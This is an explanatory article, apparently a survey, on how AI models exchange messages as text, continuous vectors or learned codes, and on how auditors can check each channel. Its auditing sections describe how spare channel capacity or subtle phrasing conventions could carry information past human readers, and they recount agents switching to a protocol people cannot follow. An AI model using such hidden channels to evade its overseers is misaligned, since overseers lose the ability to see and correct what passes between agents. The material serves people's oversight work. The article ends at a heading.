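# Discrete and continuous communication channels between AI models, and how well each can be audited

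## Three ways for one model to send a message to another

A multi-agent system is a set of AI models that split a task and pass their results to one another. Typically, one language model drafts a plan, another criticises it and a third carries it out. The models usually send these results as ordinary text, so anyone with the logs can read them. Researchers have since built two other ways to send messages, neither of which uses words. A model can send numbers directly from its own computation, or it can send entries from a list of codes that the models learned in training.

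That is a problem for anyone who has to check the system from outside, such as an operator, a safety team or a regulator. Some researchers argue that learned codes ease the problem, though others doubt it. Their reasoning is that each code comes from a finite list, so an auditor can count and compare its uses, which is much harder with raw numbers. It is hard to follow or settle this disagreement without knowing what each kind of message consists of and what an auditor would want to know about it.

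### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the earlier tokens and outputs a new list of the same length. Each of these new lists is called a hidden state, so there is one per token per layer, often with 4,096 numbers or more. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token based on those scores, adds it to the text and repeats.

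The model also fills a key-value cache as it processes text. Attention, the operation that mixes in information from earlier tokens, needs two more lists per token at each layer, a key and a value. The model stores these so it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text and becomes a layer-by-layer record of what the model has processed.

When a model picks a token, it discards information about which other tokens it nearly chose and how close the choice was. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen works on communication without text, puts the most a single token can convey at about 15 to 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A hidden state takes more than 40,000 bits to store, but the survey notes that this figure is a poor guide to how much a receiver can use. Developers who bypass text want to keep the discarded detail and save the time spent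 writing a message out and processing it again.

### One message, three logs

Suppose an accounts department runs two models. The sender has processed an invoice and its purchase order. The receiver has processed neither, and it must pay the invoice, hold it, reject it or pass it to a human clerk. The invoice bills for 120 units but the order was for 100, so the right action is to hold. Picking one of four actions takes two bits of information.

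In a text channel, the sender writes a sentence and the receiver processes it like any other prompt. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) states that nearly all AI systems communicate this way today.

A model can send a continuous latent message instead of text. In Interlat, the system that *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) introduces, the software collects the sender's last-layer hidden states and feeds them into the receiver's input, where word embeddings would normally go. Two marker tokens show where the message begins and ends, and a small trained adapter rescales the hidden states before they reach the receiver. Other systems send a weighted blend of word embeddings or the sender's key-value cache. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, call all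 of these latent communication, meaning any protocol that transmits continuous internal representations without first decoding them into language.

With a learned code, the sender again produces a vector, but a quantiser replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook and transmits only that entry's number. The receiver looks the number up in its own copy of the codebook. *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shared codebook with at most 32 entries, so each number fits in 5 bits. The invoice system can use a codebook of that size and send three numbers per message.

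An outsider who opens the log would find one of these:

| Channel | Entry in the log | Upper limit on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Hold this invoice. It bills for 120 units and the order was for 100." | About 20 tokens, or 300 to 340 bits |
| Continuous latent message | 0.0173, −1.2046, 0.3318 and so on, for 81,920 numbers | About 2.6 million bits of storage |
| Learned code | 17, 4, 29 | 15 bits |

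The middle row assumes that the message contains twenty hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, at 32 bits per number, and that someone chose to save them. When both models run on the same chip, one may simply read memory that the other has just filled, and the log for that message is empty unless the developer adds code to save the vectors.

### Discrete messages and readable messages

Text is also discrete. A computer stores the sentence about the invoice as a row of token numbers from a finite list, and a log of those numbers would look much like the code log, only longer. Text is readable because a table turns each number into a piece of a word, and because a community of people knows the words. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, with the content held in their heads.

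A machine-learned codebook also has a table, but this table maps the number 17 to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An outsider who gets the table can look up the vector, but that doesn't tell him what 17 means.

So the contrast between discrete and continuous channels involves two differences, which people often argue about at once. One is whether the message uses a finite list of symbols or numbers on a continuous scale. The other is whether it uses human language or a code that only the models have learned. The sentence and the 81,920 numbers differ in both respects. The code log differs from the vectors only in using a finite list of symbols, and from the sentence only in not being human language. A demonstration that text is easier to audit than vectors is therefore not yet evidence about learned codes, because the advantage might come entirely from the English.

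A message drawn from a finite list can still be large. In *AI Mother Tongue* (2025), agents develop their own symbols through a learned codebook, and the codebook's size and the sequence's length together determine how much they can express. Three numbers from a list of 32 allow 32,768 different messages. A thousand numbers from the same list carry up to 5,000 bits, far more than the English sentence.

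Developers can make a channel easier or harder for people to read. Xie and Alanwar recount a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talking in English each confirmed that the other was a machine, then switched to a modem-like sound protocol that no human listener could follow. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a method for making codes more readable, which trains the codebook so that a text-recognition decoder can read the meaning back out of them. These codes carry the reasoning of a single model rather than messages between models.

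### Five questions for an auditor

Auditability, as the word is used from here on, is how well an outsider can answer five questions about a channel:

1. What did the sender send?
2. What does the message mean?
3. Did the receiver use it?
4. Has its use changed?
5. How much could pass unnoticed?

The text log and the code log both record exactly what the sender sent, in a few bytes. A log of vectors can also be exact, but keeping one requires white-box access, meaning permission to read the model's internal numbers. Those numbers alone are not enough to replay the message. Liu's survey lists what researchers should report to make such a transfer reproducible, including the exact model version, the layer, the numerical precision and the positions in the cache. An auditor would need the same information. None of the three logs is complete if the models have another way to reach each other,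 such as a shared folder that both can write to.

The meaning of the sentence is easier to check than that of the vectors, since any clerk can read the sentence. But reading it does not show whether it is true or gives the sender's actual reasons. Cárdenas Piepereit prefers text as a basis for oversight but calls it imperfect, because models can write explanations that do not reflect the computation behind their answers. To interpret the vectors, the auditor needs a tool, usually a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a stated fact from the numbers. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a chain of cooperating models and could recover the broad field of a question much better than its subfield. A probe on the invoice message might likewise detect "billing dispute" and miss "120 against 100".

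For the code, the auditor has to compile a dictionary by observing a few thousand cases and tabulating what the sender had processed, and what the receiver did, whenever a given number, such as 17, appeared. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) reports, for example, that code numbers 1 to 4 went mainly with the discovery of a target, and 5 to 8 with avoiding obstacles. Such a dictionary records correlations, and its usefulness depends on how well the auditor guessed what to tabulate.

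An auditor cannot tell from a log whether the receiver used the message, in any of the three formats. The receiver may hold every invoice above a certain sum, in which case it would have held this one whatever the sender sent. To test for this, Zhang and Emu keep the receiver and its prompt fixed, swap in a message that the sender produced from a different case, and measure whether the receiver's behaviour changes. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a similar swap as a necessary test of content. In the accounts department, the auditor would swap in the message from an invoice that was in order. If the receiver still holds the payment, the content of the original message probably made no difference to that decision. The swaps were devised for vectors, but an auditor could also use them with sentences or codes. A successful probe cannot replace this test because,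 as Yang and colleagues point out, a separately trained probe may find information that the receiver has no means of using.

The meaning of a message can also change when the sender is retrained. Suppose the auditor establishes in March that 17 goes with "hold", and the developers retrain the sender in June. The number 17 may still appear in the log, but now alongside rejected invoices, and the old dictionary will give wrong readings until somebody checks it. With 32 symbols and four actions, the auditor can check it by comparing two small tables of counts. Vectors can also be compared, but over thousands of dimensions, and a probe fitted to the old sender may be inaccurate on the new one. *LatBridge* (2026), a paper on replacing one model in a system that communicates by latent messages, advises operators to reassess safety after each replacement.

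Text can drift as well. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly referred to the same abstract figure, and shortened a full clause about somebody skating with both arms out to "the ice skater". Two models that discuss invoices all day could similarly settle on a shorthand made of English words whose meaning only they know.

How much information could pass unnoticed depends on how much more the channel can hold than the task requires. The decision about the invoice takes two bits. The code message holds fifteen, which leaves thirteen for anything else, or 13,000 bits over a thousand invoices, enough for some 1,600 characters of plain text. The sentence can hold more in principle, although most strings of twenty tokens are gibberish and would stand out. A sender could still alternate between "Hold this invoice" and "Please hold this invoice", and a receiver that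 had learned the convention would gain a bit each time from a word that human readers skip. The vectors can hold by far the most. *LatBridge* cautions against treating latent messages as private, since they may encode information about the task or the user, so the vectors could carry the supplier's bank details along with the instruction to hold. These figures are all upper limits, and how much a trained receiver could extract would have to be measured by experiment.

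### The disputed claim

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026, a different Liu from the survey's author) argues that vector quantisation converts continuous content into a finite set of symbols, or codes, whose frequencies an auditor can test with ordinary statistics. Liu also argues that the sequence of symbols is a complete record of what passed through the quantiser, and that methods that stay in continuous space cannot provide such a record. The experiments use a video model rather than messages between agents, and Liu concedes that a code number has no intrinsic meaning.

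Others think continuous states are less opaque than this suggests. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined single models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Where the vectors were necessary for the answer, its method could decode the expected reasoning steps in up to 65 to 93 per cent of the cases the models got right.

Other researchers draw the dividing line at human language. Cárdenas Piepereit objects that direct transfer leaves no text to read, encoded or otherwise. Xie and Alanwar hold that auditability is a matter of degree and that it falls when models leave the codebook people share, which would count against learned codes as well as vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that an unreliable reading of a model's internal states can lead an auditor to watch the wrong features, so causal tests should come before any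 interpretation. For cases that demand strict auditing, Liu's survey proposes sending a short visible statement with the latent message and using the protocol to bind the two, so that neither can change without the other.

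## How models exchange continuous vectors

Developers give up readable text for accuracy and speed, so the case for a more auditable channel depends partly on how large those gains are. The gains are hard to compare across designs. Papers use different models, hardware, baselines and definitions of latency, so Liu's survey does not compare reported numbers across papers. It is more useful to compare each design with the text baseline that its own developers ran.

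### Averages of word embeddings

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CIPHER, an early design that stays close to text. It is meant for debates, in which several models answer a question, receive one another's answers and revise their own.

A CIPHER model does not pick a token at each step. It multiplies each token's embedding by the probability it has computed for that token and adds up the results:

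vector = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … (one term for every token in the vocabulary)

Suppose the sender in the accounts department gives "hold" a probability of 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and "pay" 0.1. A text message would most likely contain "hold" and leave out the other two options. The CIPHER vector mixes all three embeddings in those proportions, so the receiver could in principle tell how strongly the sender favored "hold". The sender takes each vector as its next input and stops when the token nearest to the new vector is the end-of-message token. The sequence of vectors then enters the other debaters' input after the question, where word embeddings would normally go.

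CIPHER needs no training. The models must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, but their embedding tables may differ. Most of the tests used LLaMA2-70B on five sets of questions in arithmetic, school mathematics, logic and psychology. Pham and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 5.0 per cent over the same debate in text. They tested on 200 questions from each of the three largest sets, so a 0.5 per cent gain on one of those sets is about one question.

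They also describe the vectors as readable, since software can look up the nearest token to each one. For the invoice, that lookup returns "hold" and drops the 0.3 probability for "reject", which is the information CIPHER conveys beyond what text does. An operator could keep it by logging the probabilities before the averaging.

### Hidden states as input

In the basic version of Interlat, the sender first writes a plan in words, and the software saves the last-layer hidden state from just before each word. The receiver's input is then:

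[ e(x₁), …, e(xₘ), e(begin), g(h₁, …, hₙ), e(end) ]

Here x₁ to xₘ are the tokens of the task prompt, e maps a token to its embedding, "begin" and "end" are the marker tokens, h₁ to hₙ are the sender's hidden states, and g is the adapter.

The receiver needs the adapter because its first layer has only processed word embeddings, and last-layer hidden states have a different scale and layout. The adapter consists of a self-attention layer, which updates each vector in the message using information from the others, and a projection, which maps each result into the receiver's input space. When the developers removed the adapter, the receiver still wrote fluent sentences, but its success rate on household tasks fell from 70.5 to 4.1 per cent.

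The developers train the receiver and the adapter together, with three aims. The receiver should produce the right actions, its predictions should change when the software swaps in a message from a different task, and they should stay close to those the written plan would have led to. Without the third aim, the receiver could meet the second by shifting towards odd tokens unrelated to the task. To give the receiver familiar input at the start of training, the software replaces a random share of the message, from the front, with the embeddings of the plan's actual words. Without these mixed messages, the success rate was 33.1 per cent.

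A full message has about 440 vectors, and the sender has to write out its whole plan to produce them. To shorten the message, the developers freeze the receiver and the adapter and train a separate sender that generates no text. This sender feeds its last hidden state back into itself a fixed number of times, as few as eight, and those states are the message. The training rewards short messages that lead the receiver to make the same predictions as it did with the full messages.

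*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* tests all this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a limit of 20 steps per task. These are the success rates for a Qwen2.5-7B receiver, on the benchmark's "seen" and "unseen" tasks:

| Message | Seen | Unseen | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| 8 positions, sender not trained to compress | 64.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 s |
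| 8 positions, sender trained to compress | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |
| Written plan, receiver trained on such plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | not given |
| No message, receiver trained to work alone | 65.7% | 62.7% | not given |

The headline 24-fold cut in communication latency, from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, compares a long latent message with a short one and was measured on the sender without compression training. The trained sender is even faster and loses less accuracy. But a receiver that gets an eight-position message from the trained sender does only about as well as one that gets no message, slightly better on seen tasks and slightly worse on unseen ones. The full-length message has a real lead over the written plan on seen tasks but almost none on unseen ones. It saves no time, because the sender writes the plan anyway.

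The written plan scored 38.4 per cent overall on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 36.9 for Interlat. Interlat scored higher only on the hardest level, by 15.8 to 15.1. It may work best with small models. With a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver, it beat the written plan by almost seven points on unseen household tasks.

### Handing over the cache

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, send the key-value cache instead. Their system, LatentMAS, runs one model in several roles, for example as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and works as follows:

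1. The planner processes the question and its own instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It then runs for a set number of latent steps. At each step it turns its last hidden state into the next input, without choosing a word, and the cache grows by one position.
3. The software copies the cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's cache, layer by layer.
4. The critic continues as if it had processed all of that itself, adds its own latent steps and hands on the enlarged cache. Only the solver writes text.

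Step 2 has the same mismatch that Interlat's adapter addresses, since a last-layer state is not a normal input. LatentMAS corrects it with a single matrix and no training. Every model has an input table of embeddings and an output table that it uses to score tokens. The software uses least squares to find the matrix that best converts the rows of the output table into the matching rows of the input table, then applies it to each hidden state. This raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 per cent on three tasks.

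Zou and colleagues prove that a model given the sender's cache produces the same output as if it had processed the sender's inputs and latent steps itself. The proof assumes that the same model produced the cache from the same inputs, so it doesn't cover two different models.

LatentMAS improves on a single model by up to 14.6 per cent on average, but most of that gain comes from using a team rather than from exchanging caches. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-14B scored 64.7 per cent alone, 80.3 in a team that exchanged text and 80.7 in a team that exchanged caches. Zou and colleagues put the average gain over text teams at 2.8 per cent when the roles work in sequence and 4.6 per cent when several specialists send their output to a summariser. In the 24 published comparisons of Qwen3 teams working in sequence, exchanging caches scored higher than exchanging text in 18, lower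 in 4 and the same in 2, with an average lead of about 1.5 points.

Cache teams produced 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens than text teams and finished about four times as fast. On AIME, a mathematics contest, cache teams using fewer than 50 latent steps matched or beat text teams that typically wrote more than 20,000 tokens. But the cache teams were usually slower than one model working alone.

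The cache covers everything the planner has processed, not just its conclusions, and each later handover includes the earlier ones. In the accounts department, the receiver would need only one of four decisions but would get the full invoice, the purchase order and the sender's instructions, all as vectors.

### Translating between models

Two copies of a model can exchange vectors because every number plays the same role in both. This isn't true of separately trained models, because each starts training from random values and nothing in the process pushes them towards the same layout. Suppose one model represents "hold" as (1, 0) and "pay" as (0, 1), and another does the reverse. Both models work on their own, but a vector that means "hold" in the first means "pay" when copied to the second. Swapping the two numbers would fix this example, but real vectors have thousands of numbers, and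 the models may also differ in vector length, number of layers and how they split text into tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *See What I See, Know What I Think* that most work on exchanging caches has avoided the problem by using copies of one model.

Developers can learn to translate one model's vectors into another's by running the same text through both models and fitting a function from one set of vectors to the other. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, two sizes of the same family. The two models' raw caches lay far apart when plotted. A small trained network moved the larger model's vectors into part of the region that the smaller model's vectors occupy.

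For hidden states, a simpler translation may be enough. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. This transformation can be calculated directly, without training. The method then adjusts the vectors' lengths, ties them to the receiver's vocabulary and places them before the receiver's input. Interlat instead relies on training to handle the translation. A LLaMA receiver trained on messages from a Qwen sender did as well as one trained on messages from its own model family.

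Cache-to-Cache, the system that Fu and colleagues built, merges the two caches. Both models process the same prompt. The software matches their tokens by converting each receiver token to text and cutting it again with the sender's tokenizer, and it matches their layers from the last one backwards. For each pair of layers, a trained network, the fuser, computes a correction from both caches:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

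A learned switch for each layer turns the correction on or off. Training on 500,000 general-purpose samples changes only the fuser, not the two language models. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one instead of adding the correction to it, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 20.7 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for the full design.

The 48.0 is for a Qwen3-0.6B receiver and a Qwen2.5-0.5B sender. The receiver averaged 37.0 alone and 42.6 with a written message from the sender. On one benchmark, the fused version answered in 445 milliseconds and the text version in 1,596, mainly because the sender no longer had to write roughly 80 tokens. With two other senders, the fused version beat the text version by 4.2 and 3.1 points.

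Much of the improvement, however, does not require a different model. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, the system averaged 46.4. So about 9.5 of the 11 points came from adding a trained fuser and passing the receiver's own cache through it, and only 1.5 came from using a different model as the sender. The text baseline had no comparable training. The fuser is also large relative to the receiver, with 478 million parameters to the receiver's roughly 600 million.

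With a stronger sender, Qwen3-4B, the fused receiver scored 60.2 per cent on a set of science questions. Qwen3-4B alone scored 87.5 per cent in slightly less time, so an operator with access to both models would do better to ask the larger one. A more elaborate fuser raised the receiver's score to 81.0 per cent, still below Qwen3-4B's own score.

### Smaller adapters and shorter messages

The accounts department could not use Cache-to-Cache in its current form. The method matches tokens by position, so both models must have processed the same text, but the department's receiving model has processed neither document.

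*Latent Cache Flow* (2026) addresses this limit and the size of the fuser. Cache-to-Cache translates keys and values with separate networks, whereas Latent Cache Flow passes both through one shared, much narrower set of numbers and removes the receiver layers that gain nothing from the update. *Latent Cache Flow* reports that the resulting adapter is about 4 per cent of the earlier size. A variant, LCF-X, summarises the sender's whole cache in a block of fixed size, however long the original text, and the receiver can use that block even when its own text is different.

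*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) has the same goal and keeps both models frozen. Its method, XKV, computes an update from both models' caches. A public implementation, kvloom's *XKV translators*, contains 30 translators, one for each combination of six sender-receiver pairs and five datasets. Each has between 1 million and 10 million parameters. A change of model or task requires a new translator, which an auditor would have to examine separately. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses several translators at once and routes each token to a suitable one. It tests translation among Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.

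The speed advantage of exchanging vectors is clearest when a long conversation moves from one model to another. Normally the new model has to process the entire history again. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) converts the old model's cache instead. With a history of 64,000 tokens, the new model started answering 18.7 times sooner in one direction and 46.8 times sooner in the other, with no clear loss of quality. This use also hinders auditing the least, because the conversation already exists as text and the vectors are only a faster way to load it.

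### What the log would hold

The designs differ considerably in how much text they leave behind and in what an operator must save to rerun the receiver on exactly the same message.

| Design | Words available to log | What to save for an exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | The token nearest to each vector | Every vector, in order |
| Interlat, full length | The plan that the sender wrote | All the hidden states and the adapter |
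| Interlat, compressed | No written plan | The eight or more vectors and the adapter |
| LatentMAS | The prompts and the final answer | The cache from every layer at each handover, with its positions |
| Cache-to-Cache | The prompt and the final answer | The fused cache, or both original caches with the fuser and the token and layer matching |

In every case, the operator also needs the receiver's exact version, prompt and sampling settings, including the random seed if the receiver picks words at random.

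The plan from full-length Interlat is the most useful text in the table because the sender produced it in the same run as the vectors. However, it is not a transcript of the vectors, and the compression that makes Interlat faster removes the plan. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts latent steps into readable text, but that text is an interpretation of the message and could not replace the cache in a replay.

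Storage is a serious obstacle for caches. A model that keeps a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value in each of 32 layers stores 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 1,000-token invoice file takes about 131 megabytes. Eight Interlat vectors of 4,096 numbers each take about 66 kilobytes at the same precision.

Instead of storing the vectors, an operator may be able to save much less data and regenerate the message when an auditor asks for it. CIPHER's averages, LatentMAS's latent steps and the caches in Cache-to-Cache involve no random choice of words, so the prompts, settings and model weights determine them. For full-length Interlat, the operator would also need the text of the plan, because the sender may have sampled its words at random. Regeneration is only approximate across machines, because numbers are added in different orders on different chips and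 at different batch sizes, and small rounding differences can build up over many steps. A bit-for-bit replay therefore still requires the stored vectors.

Exchanging continuous vectors requires white-box access to the models. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* lists this among Interlat's limits, since companies that offer a model only through an online interface usually don't expose its hidden states. An outside auditor needs the same access to regenerate a message. If the operator has deleted the sending model's weights, the auditor has only the saved vectors, if there are any.

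## How vector quantisation turns a vector into a code

A learned code takes far less space to store than a vector. Vector quantisation, the operation that picks the code, comes from signal processing. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built it into a neural network called the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), which compresses images, speech and video into codes. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the VQ-VAE as the most popular method of its kind, and developers have since adapted it for messages between models.

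### From a vector to a number and back

A VQ-VAE has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector z. The codebook is a list of K vectors, e₁, e₂ and so on, each as long as z. To quantise z, the software measures its distance to every entry and picks the nearest:

k = argmin over j of ‖z − eⱼ‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance, and "argmin over j" means the entry number that makes this distance smallest. The decoder receives eₖ instead of z and reconstructs the input from it.

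When one model sends codes to another, the sender runs the encoder and the receiver takes the decoder's place. The sender transmits only the index k, and the receiver looks up eₖ in its own copy of the codebook.

Suppose the sender in the accounts department sums up each invoice in two numbers. The first rises with the mismatch between invoice and order, and the second rises when the supplier is unfamiliar. (Real vectors have many more numbers, and none of them comes with a label.) The codebook has four entries, and the sender processes two invoices, which its encoder turns into (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4):

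| Code | Entry | Squared distance from (0.8, 0.3) | Squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.52 |

For example, the 0.13 is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)². Code 2 is nearest in both cases, so the receiver gets (1, 0) both times. The mismatch was larger on one invoice than the other, but neither the receiver nor an auditor with the codebook can recover that difference from the message.

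In this codebook, every vector whose first number is above 0.5 and whose second is below 0.5 becomes code 2. A large change inside that region doesn't change the logged code, while a tiny change across its edge, from (0.8, 0.49) to (0.8, 0.51), changes it from 2 to 4. An auditor who sees a new code therefore can't tell from the log whether the sender's internal state changed a lot or hardly at all.

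Training affects what the codes leave out. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed images of 128 by 128 pixels into 32 by 32 grids of codes, each chosen from a list of 512. The codes took about 42 times fewer bits than the images, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. With speech, the reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation, and the decoder could reproduce the words in another speaker's voice. Someone auditing the speech codes would therefore have access to the words but very little information about how they were spoken.

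### How the encoder and the codebook learn

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad its output is. The training software calculates the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each internal number changed slightly, then adjusts the network to lower the loss.

The codebook lookup blocks this process. If z moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3), the receiver still gets (1, 0), so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the edge of the region, the output jumps, so it has no slope there. The encoder therefore gets no information about how to change.

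Van den Oord and colleagues get round this with the straight-through estimator, an earlier technique. The software calculates the gradient for the vector that the decoder received and copies it, unchanged, to the encoder's output. Programmers usually write it like this:

vector passed on = z + sg[eₖ − z]

Here sg means "stop gradient", which treats whatever is in the brackets as constant when calculating gradients. The sum equals eₖ, so the decoder gets the codebook entry. But the gradient is calculated as if any change in z changed the decoder's input by the same amount.

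Suppose the receiver holds the first invoice when it should have passed it to a clerk, and raising the second number it received would lower the loss. The straight-through estimator pushes the encoder's second number up. After enough updates, z may reach (0.8, 0.51), and the quantiser will pick code 4.

The copied gradient is an approximation, because the software computes it at (1, 0) and applies it at (0.8, 0.3). *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* calls the result biased but effective. According to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026), the squared error in the gradient shrinks in step with the squared distance between z and its entry, as long as the loss is smooth nearby. So a codebook that fits the encoder's vectors well also gives the encoder a better training signal.

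The estimator does nothing for the codebook itself, since the entry sits inside the brackets. Two extra terms in the loss take care of that:

L = task loss + ‖sg[z] − eₖ‖² + β‖z − sg[eₖ]‖²

In the original VQ-VAE, the task loss is the error in reconstructing the input, but in a multi-agent system it can be any measure of how well the agents did. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards z. The last term, the commitment loss, moves z towards the entry. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook adjusted to them. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

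For the first invoice, the two terms use the same distance and add up to 0.13 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.1625. With a step size of 0.1, the codebook loss moves entry 2 from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06). The commitment loss would move z from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.285) if the software could change z directly. In practice, training changes the encoder's weights so that z moves roughly that way.

Many developers replace the codebook loss with a moving average. The best position for an entry is the average of all the vectors that pick it, but the software processes only a small batch at a time, so it keeps running totals for each entry:

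N ← γN + (1 − γ) × (number of vectors in the batch that picked the entry)

m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of those vectors)

entry = m / N

Suppose γ is 0.99, entry 2 starts with N = 2 and m = (2, 0), and both invoices are in the batch. N stays at 2 and m becomes (1.994, 0.007), so the entry moves from (1, 0) to (0.997, 0.0035), which is one per cent of the way to the average of the two invoices, (0.7, 0.35).

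Van den Oord and colleagues described this version in an appendix and did not use it in their own experiments, but it is now standard. *InsightTok* (2026) uses it in an image system with a codebook of 16,384 entries. In the video experiments described earlier, Liu sets γ to 0.90, so entries move ten times as far per update as they would at 0.99. With either method, the vector assigned to a code number keeps changing until training ends.

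### Codebook collapse

A developer may provide thousands of entries and find that the encoder uses only a few, a problem called codebook collapse. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute it to the encoder changing while the codebook is learning. Each lookup updates only the entry it selects. If the encoder's outputs move away, the other entries stay where they were and may never be selected again.

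Suppose that early in training the encoder's first number shifts from between 0 and 1 to between 3 and 4. Entries 2 and 4 are now nearer to every output than entries 1 and 3, so they move with the encoder's outputs while entries 1 and 3 drop out of use. Larger batches should help, because more entries then get an update before the encoder's outputs shift again. Lu and colleagues found that reconstructions improved as they raised the batch size.

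The problem can be severe with large codebooks. In the same tests, an older method with 64 numbers per entry used 66 per cent of a 64-entry codebook, 3 per cent of a 1,024-entry one and almost none of an 8,912-entry one. When Fang and colleagues compared methods with 65,536 available codes, plain vector quantisation used 0.2 per cent of them, moving averages raised this to 65.5 per cent, and the best recent variant reached 99.9 per cent. Since 0.2 per cent is about 131 codes, a log of the plain version would contain 16-bit numbers that could each carry only about seven bits of information.

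With fewer codes for the same invoices, an auditor has less to tabulate, but each code covers a more varied group of cases, so its dictionary entry is vaguer.

Usage, the share of entries that the encoder picks at least once, is the simplest way to detect collapse. Perplexity also takes account of how often it picks each one:

perplexity = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of messages that use code k. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) describes perplexity as the effective number of active entries. If four codes are used equally, perplexity is 4. If one code accounts for 97 per cent of messages and the other three for one per cent each, usage is still 100 per cent but perplexity is only about 1.2. Liu's eight-entry codebook ended training with a perplexity of 4.6. *DES-JEPA* (2026), which describes a model of event sequences, reports a perplexity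 of about 500 for a 768-entry codebook, and notes that a high value does not mean every code can be decoded to something unique.

Low perplexity can be normal when a task usually calls for the same message. If 95 per cent of invoices are in order, a sender that works well will use the code for "pay" most of the time. The two agents in *AI Mother Tongue* settled on a single sequence of codes in a game where cooperation always gave the highest joint reward, so there was little else to communicate. To tell a collapsed codebook from a repetitive task, the auditor has to check whether invoices that need different treatment get the same code.

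Developers have several ways to prevent collapse. They can start the codebook from real encoder outputs instead of random values, as Liu did. They can also reset dead entries:

- *InsightTok* keeps a running count for each entry and moves the entry to a randomly chosen encoder output when the count falls below 1.
- Liu checks every 200 steps for entries with less than one per cent of an equal share, and replaces each with the most variable vector in the batch.
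- *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) samples its replacements from the current batch, and gives each one the average usage count so that it doesn't immediately qualify for another reset.
- *DiVeQ* (2025) argues for adding entries where many inputs already share one, since a new entry there reduces the average error most.

Lu and colleagues instead update the entries that were not picked. One of their methods pulls every entry towards the current z and pulls the nearer ones harder. The other passes the whole codebook through a small network, so that a change made for one entry shifts all of them. In tests on pictures of faces, both methods kept nearly every entry in use.

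*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* adds random noise to each vector before the lookup, which spreads usage across neighbouring codes. If such noise stays on after training, the log becomes less predictable. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the vector (0.8, 0.3) would get a code other than 2 about 2 per cent of the time. This would happen about 29 per cent of the time for (0.6, 0.4), which lies closer to the edges.

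Resets also affect an auditor directly, because they assign a new, unrelated vector to an existing code number. Code 3 might appear with unfamiliar suppliers one week and, after a reset, become a second code for mismatches. Any dictionary made before the reset is then wrong for that number.

Fang and colleagues prove that a codebook can use all its entries and still have a high error, meaning a large average squared distance between z and its entry. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the codebook with the lowest possible error uses all its entries. In their tests, the error predicted the quality of the reconstructed images far better than usage did. An auditor should therefore ask for the error as well as the usage figures.

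### What other quantisers leave in the log

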